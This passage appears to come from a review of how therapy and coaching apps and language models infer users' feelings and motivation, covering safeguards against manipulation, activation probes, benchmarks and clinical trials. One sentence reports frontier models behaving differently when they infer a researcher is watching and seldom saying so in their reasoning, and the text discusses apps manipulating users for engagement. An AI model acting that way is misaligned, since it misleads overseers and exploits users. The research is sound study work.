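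Commercial aims can also affect what the app learns. Williams and colleagues note that user feedback is free for companies to collect and that training on it can increase use of the product. A physiotherapist succeeds when the patient no longer needs treatment, but an app judged by daily use does worse when patients recover and stop using it.

### Testing the safeguards

Nofshin and colleagues describe an assistant that raises a patient's discount factor or makes exercise less of a burden. They say it should help only people who already have a long-term goal, and it must not change that goal. This rules out persuading the patient to accept a stiff shoulder. It also separates Diana's case from Bob's, if Diana had set herself a fitness goal and Bob had never wanted to believe in conspiracies. The condition can separate them because it depends on what each person already wanted, which the table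 of rewards leaves out.

This condition doesn't protect the patient who exercises on an inflamed joint to save a streak, because that patient's goal is still a working shoulder. Kanwal and Tran distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values, and an app could change any of the others while leaving the goal alone. The condition also doesn't protect Derek, whose assistant makes him miserable in pursuit of the goal he chose.

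People also change their goals for good reasons. A patient might decide after two months that their shoulder works well enough for everyday life. Nofshin and colleagues' simulated assistant was penalized far more for a dropout than it was rewarded for a recovery, so it had a strong incentive to keep such a patient going. The condition should therefore also forbid the app from making it harder for patients to change their goals. Designers would also need to check for lasting effects, which the model leaves out.

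Zahedi and colleagues list further safeguards for robots that shape behaviour, including openness about the adaptation, consent, a way to opt out, no more influence than necessary and records for later audit. They did not test these safeguards. Consent and opting out share a weakness because a person's answer depends on when they are asked. Diana would agree to more nudges when she feels energised but refuse them after a week on the sofa.

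Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people express preferences about changes in their own preferences, which their model can't yet represent directly. In the therapy app, the patient could decide at the start which kinds of encouragement the app may use and on which days, and set a date to review that decision. The patient should still be able to stop at any time, because Derek's request was sincere and he would need a way out.

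Sharma and colleagues offer a test that depends less on timing. They ask whether the person's beliefs are accurate, their value judgements are their own and their actions are in line with their values. They don't count a change in behaviour as harmful in itself. Showing the patient an honest graph of progress passes the first part of the test, but exaggerating the progress fails it, even if it gets the patient to do the same exercises. The part about values is harder to apply, because an app can't easily tell whether a new enthusiasm for exercise is the patient's own.

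Even the most cautious of the eight standards becomes useful if the app has gentler options. Suppose Diana's trainer could put out her running shoes without saying anything. This leaves her tired, but tired Diana values it at 15 and energised Diana at −50. Tired Diana values the trainer doing nothing at 10 and energised Diana at −100, so both prefer the shoes and the standard allows it. A therapy app might start by making sessions shorter or more comfortable, and use pressure only if the patient has asked for it.

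Averages can't show whether these safeguards protect the people who need them most. If an app served 980 of 1,000 patients well and manipulated the other 20, the same 2% share as in Williams and colleagues' experiment, a check on average quality would show 98% good replies. The designers would have to check separately how the app treats patients who seem lonely, dependent or easily persuaded.

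## How well do language models infer what users feel and want?

Suppose the therapy app runs on a language model, and the patient types "Skipped again, will try tomorrow." The planners in the earlier sections would update the probability that the patient is in pain. A language model processes the message as part of its context, which is all the text supplied to it, including earlier messages and any notes the app has saved. From that text it computes activations, long lists of internal numbers that determine its next words. Anything the model has inferred about the patient is somewhere in the context and the activations, rather than in a single stored probability, and may never appear in a reply.

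*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes an assistant that stores information about its user and selects different parts of it for each request. This also complicates inference, because the assistant may consider a user's sore shoulder when giving advice on exercise but leave it out when giving advice on sleep.

Several methods from earlier sections need an explicit probability. Without one, the app can't calculate whether a question is worth asking, and its designers can't see that its confidence that the user has low motivation has reached 98%. They may not be able to learn this from the model's written reasoning either. *User awareness in frontier models* reports that leading models, including Claude Sonnet 5, can behave differently when they infer that the user is a particular AI researcher, and that they rarely acknowledge this in their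 reasoning.

### Reading out the estimate

The simplest method is to ask the model how motivated the patient seems. But the model generates its answer as new text, which may not match the information that shaped its advice. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained decoders that describe the user from the model's activations. These decoders outperformed asking the model directly.

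A linear probe is a simpler tool that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations and converts it into a probability, for example that the user is over 64. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in an open model, LLaMa2Chat-13B. They had language models write conversations in which the user had a known attribute. They then added the start of a sentence about that attribute ("I think the age of this user is") and trained the probes on the activations at that point. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on synthetic conversations held back from training.

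Nineteen people then used the chatbot with a dashboard that displayed these estimates. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, they were right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%).

A probe can accurately show what a model has inferred about a user even when that inference is wrong. A chatbot began suggesting dresses to a man who had said nothing about his gender, and the dashboard showed that the model had classified him as a woman. The estimates also affected the replies. When he later set his socioeconomic status to "low", the chatbot cut his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues found similar representations of users in several other open models.

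Those probes covered demographics, which matter less for a therapy app than feelings. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, included the user's apparent emotional state, which could be neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad or excited. They asked three small open models multiple-choice questions about the users in real chats and in prompts designed to trick chatbots, and averaged each model's answers over several wordings and orders of the options. They then learned to compress the model's activations into 128 numbers that let a second copy of the model reproduce the answers without seeing the conversation.

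Across 13 attributes, probes trained on messages in which users stated an attribute outright had F1 scores of 0.98 or 0.99 on similar messages, but about 0.4 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on such conversations. These figures measure agreement with the model's own multiple-choice answers, so a probe could score 1 even if the model had misjudged every user.

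All three models also defaulted to a user who was male, European, middle-income and emotionally neutral. A model may therefore infer that a patient who types very little is calm because there is little evidence of anything else.

### Naming a state and predicting what follows

The therapy app must correctly label what a patient feels or wants and also predict what a patient in pain will probably do, since inverse planning gets its evidence from those predictions. In *DialToM*, Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) tested the two abilities separately on transcripts of counselling, emotional support and attempts to persuade people to donate to charity.

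In the naming task, a model reads part of a conversation and must pick the right description of a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust from four options. In the forecasting task, it sees only a description of all six mental states and must pick the conversation that came next. The wrong options closely resemble the right one. The table gives average scores over the three kinds of conversation. Guessing would score about 25%.

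| Model | Names the state | Forecasts the dialogue | Forecasts it when the wrong options are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.5% | 83.5% | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9% | 29.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 96.7% | 21.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 15.9% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.9% | 9.9% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.7% | 11.2% | 63.8% |

Eleven of the 14 models averaged above 80% at naming, but only the two Gemini Pro models averaged above 25% at forecasting. The task is at least solvable, since a professional counsellor got every answer right on 20 of the counselling questions. An expert co-author and Gemini 3 Pro each scored 80% on the same 20.

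The other models may still be able to connect feelings to behaviour, despite their low scores. Random guessing would score about 25%, so something must have led a model that scored 10% to favour the wrong options. GPT-4o wrote those options, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that traces of its style may remain. The models did far better when the wrong options came from unrelated conversations, though they could then find the right option by matching topics. Their scores also rose as the researchers restored the preceding dialogue, which a real assistant would normally have.

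The naming scores also need some caution, because untrained people scored only 24% to 32% on that task, about the same as guessing. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to the effort of reading long specialised dialogues. Professional checkers agreed strongly on the answers, so the questions aren't meaningless, but the gap between models and untrained people is poor evidence that models understand feelings better than ordinary people.

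Gemini 3 Pro seems to have used a method that other models could follow. When the researchers gave Gemini's written reasoning to Mistral 24B, with references to the answer options masked, Mistral's score on the counselling questions rose from 6% to 60%. GPT-5's reasoning raised it only to 7%. All 14 models tested are behind the best models of December 2026, so the size of the gap may be out of date.

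### Keeping up with a person who changes

*Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) tested whether models can follow a change in someone's beliefs. Language models wrote the test conversations around changes planned in advance. In one example, Alex assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings and then learns that it needs 24 hours' notice. The tested model has to say what Alex believes now, what Alex believed earlier and when the change happened.

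Six models averaged 63.9% on current beliefs and 67.5% on spotting when a belief changed. They averaged only 27.7% on earlier beliefs, where guessing would score 25%. The best of them, Llama 3.3 70B, reached 40.9% on earlier beliefs. Two smaller Llama models scored 12% and 16%, perhaps because they chose the new belief, which was one of the wrong options in the Alex example.

An app needs to remember a patient's earlier beliefs to interpret their earlier behaviour. If a patient has just learned that rest won't heal their shoulder, they may have skipped last week's sessions because they still believed it would. An app that recalled only the new belief could attribute the skipped sessions to low motivation. But the test used mostly older or smaller models, and phrases such as "Actually" often marked the change in belief, so it is weak evidence of how well today's best models would track a real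 patient's beliefs.

Another difficulty in real conversations is knowing whether the past matters at all. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) released 27,218 messages between ten people and an AI companion, covering up to 120 days per person. The participants consented, and the researchers reworded the messages to protect their identities. In a random sample of the participants' messages, only 3.4% depended on something outside the current thread, but the furthest message each of these relied on was typically more than 2,000 messages back.

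The researchers gave a language model each message and the three before it, and asked whether an adequate reply needed older material. It identified 6 of the 40 messages that did, and wrongly flagged 40 others. When models were instead automatically given ten earlier messages chosen without regard to relevance, 60.8% of their replies brought up the past unnecessarily. Models also used the same messages 10 to 14 percentage points more often when the messages were called "retrieved memories" instead of "earlier turns from this chat". A therapy app that overuses old messages might mention last month's bad night when the patient only wanted to know how long to hold a stretch.

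Three more recent systems, using Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, read each person's whole history and described how that person thinks, feels and decides. They recovered 86% to 89% of what the reference descriptions contained, but only 56% to 59% of what they wrote matched those descriptions.

Behnam and colleagues conclude that the systems read more into people than the people had revealed. That is plausible, but a language model also wrote the reference descriptions, which people then reviewed. The three systems agreed with one another much more than with the reference, which could mean that they all over-interpret or that the reference is too sparse. The participants didn't check the descriptions of themselves, and the test didn't cover empathy or predictions of future behaviour.

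### Why an invented user is easier

Researchers often use simulated users because they can't check a model's inferences directly against a real person's mental state. Suppose a designer tells a language model to play a patient who is keen to recover, has severe shoulder pain and is embarrassed to complain. The model bases its messages on those instructions, so the messages will probably hint at all three traits. A real patient with the same traits might type only "can't today, sorry", which hints at none of them.

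Behnam and colleagues describe several ways in which synthetic conversations make tests unrealistic. Writers usually build these conversations around the facts they plan to test, so nearly every message depends on the user's history. They also fix the user's traits in advance, and later messages seldom revise earlier ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a model shown a few retrieved messages scored 0.80 at recognising which questions written for a test could be answered from the history. The comparable score for recognising when a real message needed the history was 0.55. The written questions shared more words with their evidence than the real messages did.

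Researchers can check whether an assistant found an invented patient's pain, because it is written in the script, but with a real patient they can check only whether the assistant's claims stay within what the patient said. An assistant that guesses boldly could do well on the first test and badly on the second, because hints in a script usually point to a pain that the writer planned.

### Training on a mind that someone wrote

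Simulated minds can still be useful for training, since they supply something that ordinary chat records lack: replies from an assistant that knew what the user was feeling. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mind2Dialogue*, generate such replies as follows:

1. Choose a persona and a situation that gives the user a reason to seek help, such as grief or an everyday need.
2. Before each message, update a record of the user's state, including unresolved goals, trust in the assistant, long-held values and current mood.
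3. Write the user's message from that state, varying whether the user asks for information, makes a request or just talks.
4. Show the same state to an "oracle" assistant, which writes the reply. That reply then influences the next update.
5. Discard conversations that are incomplete or contradict the persona.
6. Train a separate model, the student, to produce the oracle's replies from the visible conversation alone.

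The student never sees the state, so it has to learn which replies tend to suit people who write in a certain way. The 8,244 training examples also include 4,932 questions and answers about the simulated users. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training for three small open models.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing replies that respect a user's preferences | 23.4 → 56.8 | 24.5 → 65.4 | 52.5 → 79.1 |
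| Choosing a reply that fits unstated preferences | 32.0 → 42.0 | 23.9 → 37.5 | 30.1 → 40.3 |
| Inferring what a story character believes | 31.0 → 44.0 | 18.5 → 43.3 | 30.2 → 22.0 |
| Predicting what the character will do | 23.5 → 31.0 | 39.5 → 57.3 | 59.2 → 52.2 |

All three models became much better at following preferences, but OLMo became worse at reasoning about the beliefs and actions of story characters. Better personalisation therefore doesn't guarantee a better understanding of minds. The trained Qwen model still scored far below GPT-5-mini, which reached 90.8% on the first test without this training.

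For Llama, the dialogues alone raised the first score to 66.0%, while the questions alone lowered it to 22.7%. The questions helped most with multiple-choice tests, whose format the student had practised. Wang and colleagues tested which parts of the simulator made its users' messages more specific to their personas, but this test doesn't establish how much the oracle's view of the user's state contributed to the student's gains.

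The method also has a weakness that follows from its mathematics. With enough data and a flexible enough student, training leads to

P(reply | conversation) = Σₛ P(s | conversation) × P(oracle's reply | conversation, s)

where s is the hidden state. The student therefore learns a mixture of the replies that an informed assistant would give. Suppose a conversation is equally likely to come from a patient in pain and an unmotivated one. An oracle that knows the cause lightens the exercise for the first and encourages the second, so the student learns to do each half the time. With the payoffs for a serious injury, this has an expected value of −1, compared with 3 for always lightening the exercise and 9 for asking, if the answer is reliable and asking costs nothing.

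Always giving the most likely reply wouldn't solve the problem, because that means acting on the more likely cause, which can be the worse choice. The oracle doesn't need to ask what is wrong, so its replies are a poor source of examples of when to ask. Wang and colleagues list drawing out real users' intentions as future work.

GPT-4o-mini played both the user and the oracle, so the student may have learned how that model portrays people expressing their feelings. Human reviewers checked 1,240 of the conversations and judged 98% of them coherent and consistent, but they were assessing whether the replies fitted the written state. No real users tried the trained models.

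### Detecting distress

Distress is harder to infer because a user may hide it, and missing it can be dangerous. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5, a deployed model, represents emotions. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then found the pattern of activations that distinguished each emotion from the rest.

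These patterns respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user says they feel great because Tylenol has taken away their pain, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" pattern became stronger, although the user still sounded happy. A monitor based on that pattern might catch a danger the user hadn't noticed, but detecting an alarming situation doesn't show that the user is frightened.

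The model also uses different patterns for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion. This lets its reply differ in tone from the user's message. In eight test messages, including one from a user who dismissed weeks of chest pain as nothing, the "loving" pattern strengthened just before the reply. The emotions represented at that point predicted the reply's tone better (correlation of 0.87) than those represented at the end of the user's message (0.59). The model told the user with chest pain that it needed to be direct and began to explain that such pain required proper attention.

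Sofroniew and colleagues had more trouble finding a lasting record of how someone feels in the model's activations. They trained a probe to pick a character's emotion from 15 options, where random guessing would be right 7% of the time. The probe was right 76% of the time when the character was hiding the emotion and 39% when the character was discussing a neutral topic. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the synthetic dialogues. The researchers suggest that instead of keeping a lasting record, the model may recover the emotion from earlier in the conversation when it is needed. If so, a monitor that reads the activations at a single moment could miss distress the user expressed earlier.

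None of these experiments measures how often a chatbot misses distress or raises a false alarm in everyday use. Even a good detector would raise many false alarms, because most conversations involve no serious distress. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves serious distress, and the detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would catch 90 that involve serious distress, miss 10 and wrongly flag 999 others, so only about one alert in twelve would be correct.

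Asking how someone is coping does little harm if they are fine, so a chatbot could reasonably do that after a weak signal. Ending the conversation or contacting someone else would need much stronger evidence.

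## Have these methods helped people in trials?

COACH, a system that helps people with dementia wash their hands, kept an explicit belief about each user, and its operators could watch that belief change on a screen. It is an early case of a POMDP with hidden psychological states working with real patients. Hoey, Poupart and colleagues (2009), in *Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video*, describe how it worked. A camera above the sink tracked the person's hands and the towel. From their positions, COACH estimated how far the washing had got, along with three things about the person that a camera can't record:

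- dementia level, a hidden trait that the model kept fixed for the whole trial;
- responsiveness, meaning how detailed a prompt had to be to work, if any would, which could change from day to day;
- awareness of the task, which could change within a single wash.

COACH could wait, give a short spoken prompt, give a more detailed one, add a video demonstration or call a caregiver. Finishing the task earned a large reward. Prompts lowered the total reward, because they make people feel less independent, and lowered it more if the prompt was detailed or the person already knew what to do. The model had 207,360 states, and computing an approximate policy took 42 hours.

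### Six people at a sink

*The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) tested COACH in a care home in Toronto. Six people washed their hands once each weekday for eight weeks, alternating between two weeks without COACH and two weeks with it. Without COACH, a caregiver helped as usual. With COACH, she left the room and came back only if the system called her or she saw a need. The table gives each person's averages, first without COACH and then with it.

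| Participant | Steps done without the caregiver (of 5) | Interactions with the caregiver |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, 88, severe dementia | 0.38 → 1.33 | 15.2 → 15.6 |
| Man, 81 | 3.60 → 4.53 | 4.1 → 1.3 |
| Woman, 92 | 4.10 → 5.00 | 2.0 → 0 |
| Woman, 89 | 4.57 → 5.00 | 2.1 → 1.9 |
| Woman, 73 | 4.95 → 5.00 | 0.1 → 0 |
| Woman, 87 | 5.00 → 5.00 | 0.2 → 0 |

For the five people with moderate dementia, interactions with the caregiver fell by about 60%. Two of the five, the man and the 92-year-old woman, account for more than 90% of that fall. Two others could already wash their hands almost unaided. The improvement generally faded when the researchers took COACH away and returned when they brought it back, so practice is an unlikely explanation. But Mihailidis and colleagues say the sample was too small to draw conclusions about how well COACH would work more widely.

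It is also unclear how much the prompts contributed. COACH gave 147 correct prompts, and people completed the right step after only 30 of them. Mihailidis and colleagues suggest that COACH may have helped by waiting, since people sometimes resumed the task after a pause longer than most caregivers would allow. If so, some of the benefit came from the caregiver leaving the room, and a device that waited without prompting might have achieved part of it.

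COACH also gave 152 unnecessary prompts. Of these, 107 were to use the soap, and 59 of those came after the person had finished washing. This happened because the designers had made COACH's estimated probability that the hands were clean fall slowly over time, so that the system could recover from wrongly registering that the person was done. If someone dried their hands slowly, the estimate could fall all the way back to "not washed". One woman would ask what she had done wrong and then tell the machine to shut up.

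In one session, the 89-year-old woman rinsed her hands and began to dry them without using soap. COACH gave a short prompt after about half a minute and then a video, but she responded to neither. Its estimate shifted to a person who was never aware of the task and whom no prompt could reach, so it called the caregiver, who pointed at the soap. Yet when COACH asked this woman to use the soap, she would often reply, "No thank you, I don't want to," which showed that she had understood. COACH had no speech recognition, and its model had no separate state for a person who didn't respond because she didn't want to. Calling the caregiver worked because she would use the soap when a person asked, but COACH had the wrong explanation for her behaviour.

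### Less therapist time for people in pain

The next trial is much larger and concerns pain directly. *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, Krein and colleagues, 2016) describes a planned trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for chronic back pain. The therapy teaches people skills for managing pain and staying active. Therapists are scarce, and some patients improve after a session or two while others need many more, so a reinforcement learning system would decide each week how much of a therapist's time each patient received.

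The trial, published in 2022, enrolled 278 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Their average age was 64, and 89% were men. The comparison group was offered ten weekly 45-minute telephone sessions with a therapist. The other group answered short automated calls every day. *Artificial Intelligence May Help More Patients Access Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Chronic Pain* (Psychiatric News, 2022) reports that these calls covered step counts, sleep, pain intensity, how much pain interfered with life, mood, confidence and practice of the skills. Each week the system chose whether a patient would get a 45-minute call, a 15-minute call or a recorded message from a therapist.

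The system had no hidden state for pain or motivation. Healio's *For chronic pain, AI-assisted therapy may be just as good* (2022) explains that the system scored each patient's week from the reported steps and pain interference, then scored each of the three kinds of session. The system also learned from how similar patients had responded. A week with few steps therefore counted as poor, whatever the cause. The patients' daily answers largely served the purpose of a belief in a POMDP, and the system had enough data to make a decision 94% of the time.

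This was a non-inferiority trial. In such a trial, researchers decide in advance how much worse a new treatment could be and still be acceptable, then test whether they can rule out anything worse than that. This is a stronger result than finding no significant difference, which a trial can achieve simply by being too small. The main measure was a disability score from 0 to 24, where lower is better. Neuroscience News reprinted the trial's abstract, which gives these differences between the groups:

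- at three months, the adaptive group scored 0.72 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.06 lower to 0.62 higher;
- at six months, it scored 1.24 points lower, with an interval from 2.48 lower to no difference.

Both results met the non-inferiority criterion. At six months, 37% of the adaptive group had a clinically meaningful improvement in disability, compared with 19% of the other group. The adaptive programme needed about 135 minutes of therapist time per patient, 30% of the 450 minutes that weekly 45-minute sessions would take. Based on simulations before the trial, Piette and colleagues had expected it to need 44%.

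That is probably the most useful result in this section, since the same number of therapists could treat far more people. It is weaker evidence about the learning algorithm, because only one group received the daily calls, and reporting on your steps and pain every day may help by itself. The adaptive group also completed all ten weeks more often (82% compared with 57%), but that may be because a recorded message is easier to fit into a week than a 45-minute call. A third group with the same daily calls and a simple rule, such as shortening the sessions whenever step counts rose, would have shown whether the learning added anything.

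### Nudges to walk more

The largest trial did compare several ways of choosing the same kind of help. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users in the United States who walked fewer than 8,000 steps a day to four groups for 60 days. The control group received no new messages. The other three groups received one message a day from the same library, at 6 a.m. or 3 p.m., on one of six themes such as planning, ability or making exercise a priority.

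The three groups differed only in how the app chose the theme and the time. For the first group, it chose both at random. For the second, it sent more messages about whatever theme the person had scored lowest in a survey of their capability, opportunity and motivation at the start. Someone who scored 2 out of 5 on making exercise a priority and 4 on the other five themes would get 37.5% of their messages about priorities and 12.5% about each of the others. This fixed rule is the closest any of these trials came to asking people what held them back and acting on the answer.

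For the third group, a reinforcement learning algorithm called a contextual bandit predicted how each of the twelve combinations of theme and time would change a person's steps over the next 24 hours. It then picked either the combination with the best prediction or a random one. By the paper's formula, 70% to 80% of the choices were random, but the sentence after the formula implies 20% to 30%. The algorithm used the survey answers, age, weight, recent steps and the person's ratings of earlier messages. It had no hidden state and didn't plan beyond the next day.

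The table shows average daily steps for the 7,711 people whose data the researchers analysed.

| Group | Month before | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 5,660 | 6,050 | 5,949 |
| Random messages | 5,594 | 6,061 | 5,948 |
| Messages chosen from the survey | 5,615 | 6,055 | 5,969 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5,606 | 6,282 | 6,096 |

Everyone walked more, including the control group, which received nothing, so the effect is measured as the difference between groups. In the first month, the reinforcement learning group gained about 296 more steps a day than the control group, with a 95% interval of roughly 140 to 452. In the second month, the gap was 210 steps, or a couple of minutes of walking, with an interval of roughly 46 to 374.

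The second-month advantage over the control group was statistically significant, but it wasn't one of the four comparisons that Lee and colleagues had specified as their main test, none of which was significant. For instance, reinforcement learning beat random messages by 147 steps in the second month, but the interval runs from about −15 to 309. So there is reasonable evidence that the algorithm beat random messages in the first month, but it is uncertain whether the advantage lasted.

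Lee and colleagues suggest that the advantage shrank because the algorithm was rewarded only for walking in the next 24 hours, not for keeping people interested. The trial couldn't test this explanation because no group used an algorithm that accounted for longer-term effects. The same concern motivates UCB-BOLD and the model of perceived utility, which both track how today's prompt affects a person's response to later ones.

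Messages chosen from the survey did no better than random ones, with a difference of 12 steps in the second month. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to personalise help by asking about motivation once, but there are at least three possible explanations. People may not know what stops them exercising. They may know, but the reason may change from day to day, which is the explanation Lee and colleagues favour. Or the survey may have been right and the messages useless. Some evidence supports this last explanation, since messages about opportunities to exercise nearby got the worst ratings, and comments suggested that some people lacked the pavements or stairs needed to follow them.

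The learning algorithm had the same survey answers but relied most on people's earlier walking patterns, their weight and their age. The previous day's steps mattered most among the facts that changed over time. The algorithm seems to have learned mainly which people respond to which messages, without having to represent their reasons for responding.

The analysis also leaves out 43% of the people who enrolled. Some had withdrawn or turned out to be ineligible, and others hadn't worn the device enough. The researchers kept 59% of the reinforcement learning group and 55% of the control group, and the data were not missing completely at random. It is most important for a model of motivation to account for people who have lost interest, but a trial that measures steps with a wristband can't track them once they take it off. Surveys don't fill this gap, since only 39% of those analysed answered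 the final one, and 11% of the control group respondents rated the customisation of their messages favourably although they had received none.

### Prompts to brush

Oralytics is an app for people at risk of dental disease. Its outcome is easier to measure, since an electric toothbrush records how long and how well its owner brushes. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles for 70 days each. An engineering fault spoiled the data from seven of them, leaving 72 for analysis.

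Twice a day, an hour before the person usually brushed their teeth, the algorithm decided whether to send a prompt. Its inputs included recent brushing, app use and the time of day. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* also lists the number of prompts. The algorithm's reward combined the quality of the next brushing with an adjustment for how a prompt might affect later brushing. This is a simple substitute for planning ahead, but it at least allows for people getting tired of prompts.

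Oralytics kept a probability distribution over the effects of prompts, but not over the patient's motivation. It also used a single model for everyone, because 140 decisions per person seemed too few to fit a separate model for each. Two people with the same recent record would therefore have had the same chance of getting a prompt, even if one was forgetful and the other had stopped caring about their teeth.

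Every morning, the system prepared a new schedule of prompts for each person, but the phone downloaded it only when the person opened the app. Otherwise, the phone kept using the last schedule it had. The algorithm could therefore adapt least to people who had stopped opening the app, which matters for any app meant to win back people who have lost interest.

This micro-randomised trial compared prompts with no prompts at random moments in the same person's day. Each of the 72 people had 140 decision points, or about 10,000 in total. The design can show whether a prompt improves the next brushing, but not whether the app improves brushing over ten weeks, because everyone had the app. Trella and colleagues used the data to examine the algorithm's design and planned to start a second phase, a randomised controlled trial, in spring 2025.

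More recent work with the same data concerns timing. *SigmaScheduling* (2025) used brushing times from 68 of the participants to study how an app should schedule its decisions when it is unsure when someone will brush. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) also studies when to prompt. At the start of the trial, participants gave their usual weekday and weekend brushing times, and the app relied on those times throughout. A prompt that arrives after someone has brushed can't help, however well the app understands their motivation. These papers therefore deal with a more basic hidden fact, when the person is about to act, and the guess can later be checked against the toothbrush's record.

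### Testing the human model itself

Only COACH inferred anything about the person's state of mind. The other three systems reacted to what people did or reported. Their results show that adaptive help can work, at least modestly, but aren't evidence for or against modelling hidden motivation.

COACH offers two partial comparisons. The first is with its previous version, which used an ordinary MDP with no hidden variables. Mihailidis and colleagues had tested that version in a separate study with four people, and the new version also had different tracking and new prompts, so nobody could tell which change made a difference. In the second, Hoey and colleagues ran several policies on the same simulated users. A policy with complete knowledge of the user scored 7.9, the POMDP policy 4.8, a set of hand-written rules 4.6, a policy that acted on the most likely state 2.9, and doing nothing 0.5.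 The POMDP policy did not score significantly higher than either the rules or the policy that acted on the most likely state, even though the simulated users behaved as its model assumed.

Those rival policies also used COACH's belief about the person. For example, the hand-written rules gave a prompt when the probability that the person was aware fell below a threshold. The simulation therefore tested whether careful planning works better than simpler uses of a belief, but it did not test policies that had no belief to use.

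A fair trial would give two groups the same app, sensors, questions and exercises, and change only how the app chooses what to do. One version of the therapy app would keep a running estimate of the person's pain and motivation, while the other would respond to the latest answer and the attendance record. Two reasonable versions would probably differ less in their effects than an app and no app, so the trial would have to be large. Lee and colleagues calculated that they needed 1,392 people per group to detect a difference of 200 steps. Detecting a difference of 100 steps would take about four times as many people.

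Researchers may be able to compare the two versions of the therapy app with less data by randomising only on days when the versions give different advice. Suppose they give the same advice on nine days out of ten, and on the tenth the better version raises attendance from 50% to 70%. Over all days, that is a difference of only two percentage points, and researchers would need nearly 10,000 days of data for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If they randomised only on the days when the versions disagreed, they would need about 90 such days for each, or about 1,800 days of use in total. Both figures treat days as independent, which is optimistic for days from the same patient. The method would miss delayed harm, such as a joint that swells a week later, so it couldn't replace a longer trial.

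Better attendance still wouldn't show that the app had inferred the right cause. COACH's response to the woman who declined the soap was useful even though its inference about her was completely wrong. To check an inference, researchers need separate evidence of the person's state. Hoey and colleagues had someone watch the videos and rate how aware and responsive each person was. Because they had only one rater, they compared COACH's estimates with the ratings only for visible behaviour. They reported that COACH's best guess matched the rater's about 65% of the time when the rater could name the behaviour.

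Hoey and colleagues also compared COACH's estimates of dementia level with a standard memory and thinking test. COACH put the man in the middle category and the five women in the most impaired one, and the man had the highest test score. Hoey and colleagues found this encouraging, but with six people, the agreement could easily be luck. The estimates also didn't match well with how independently people could wash their hands, which is what the variable was supposed to measure. Two of the women needed almost no help, while the man needed more help than anyone else with moderate dementia.

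To test the therapy app, the physiotherapist could examine a random sample of patients soon after they skip a session and ask what happened, without seeing the app's estimate. The patients' answers could be wrong, but they would at least show whether patients report pain about 80% of the time when the app rates it 80% likely, which none of these trials tested.
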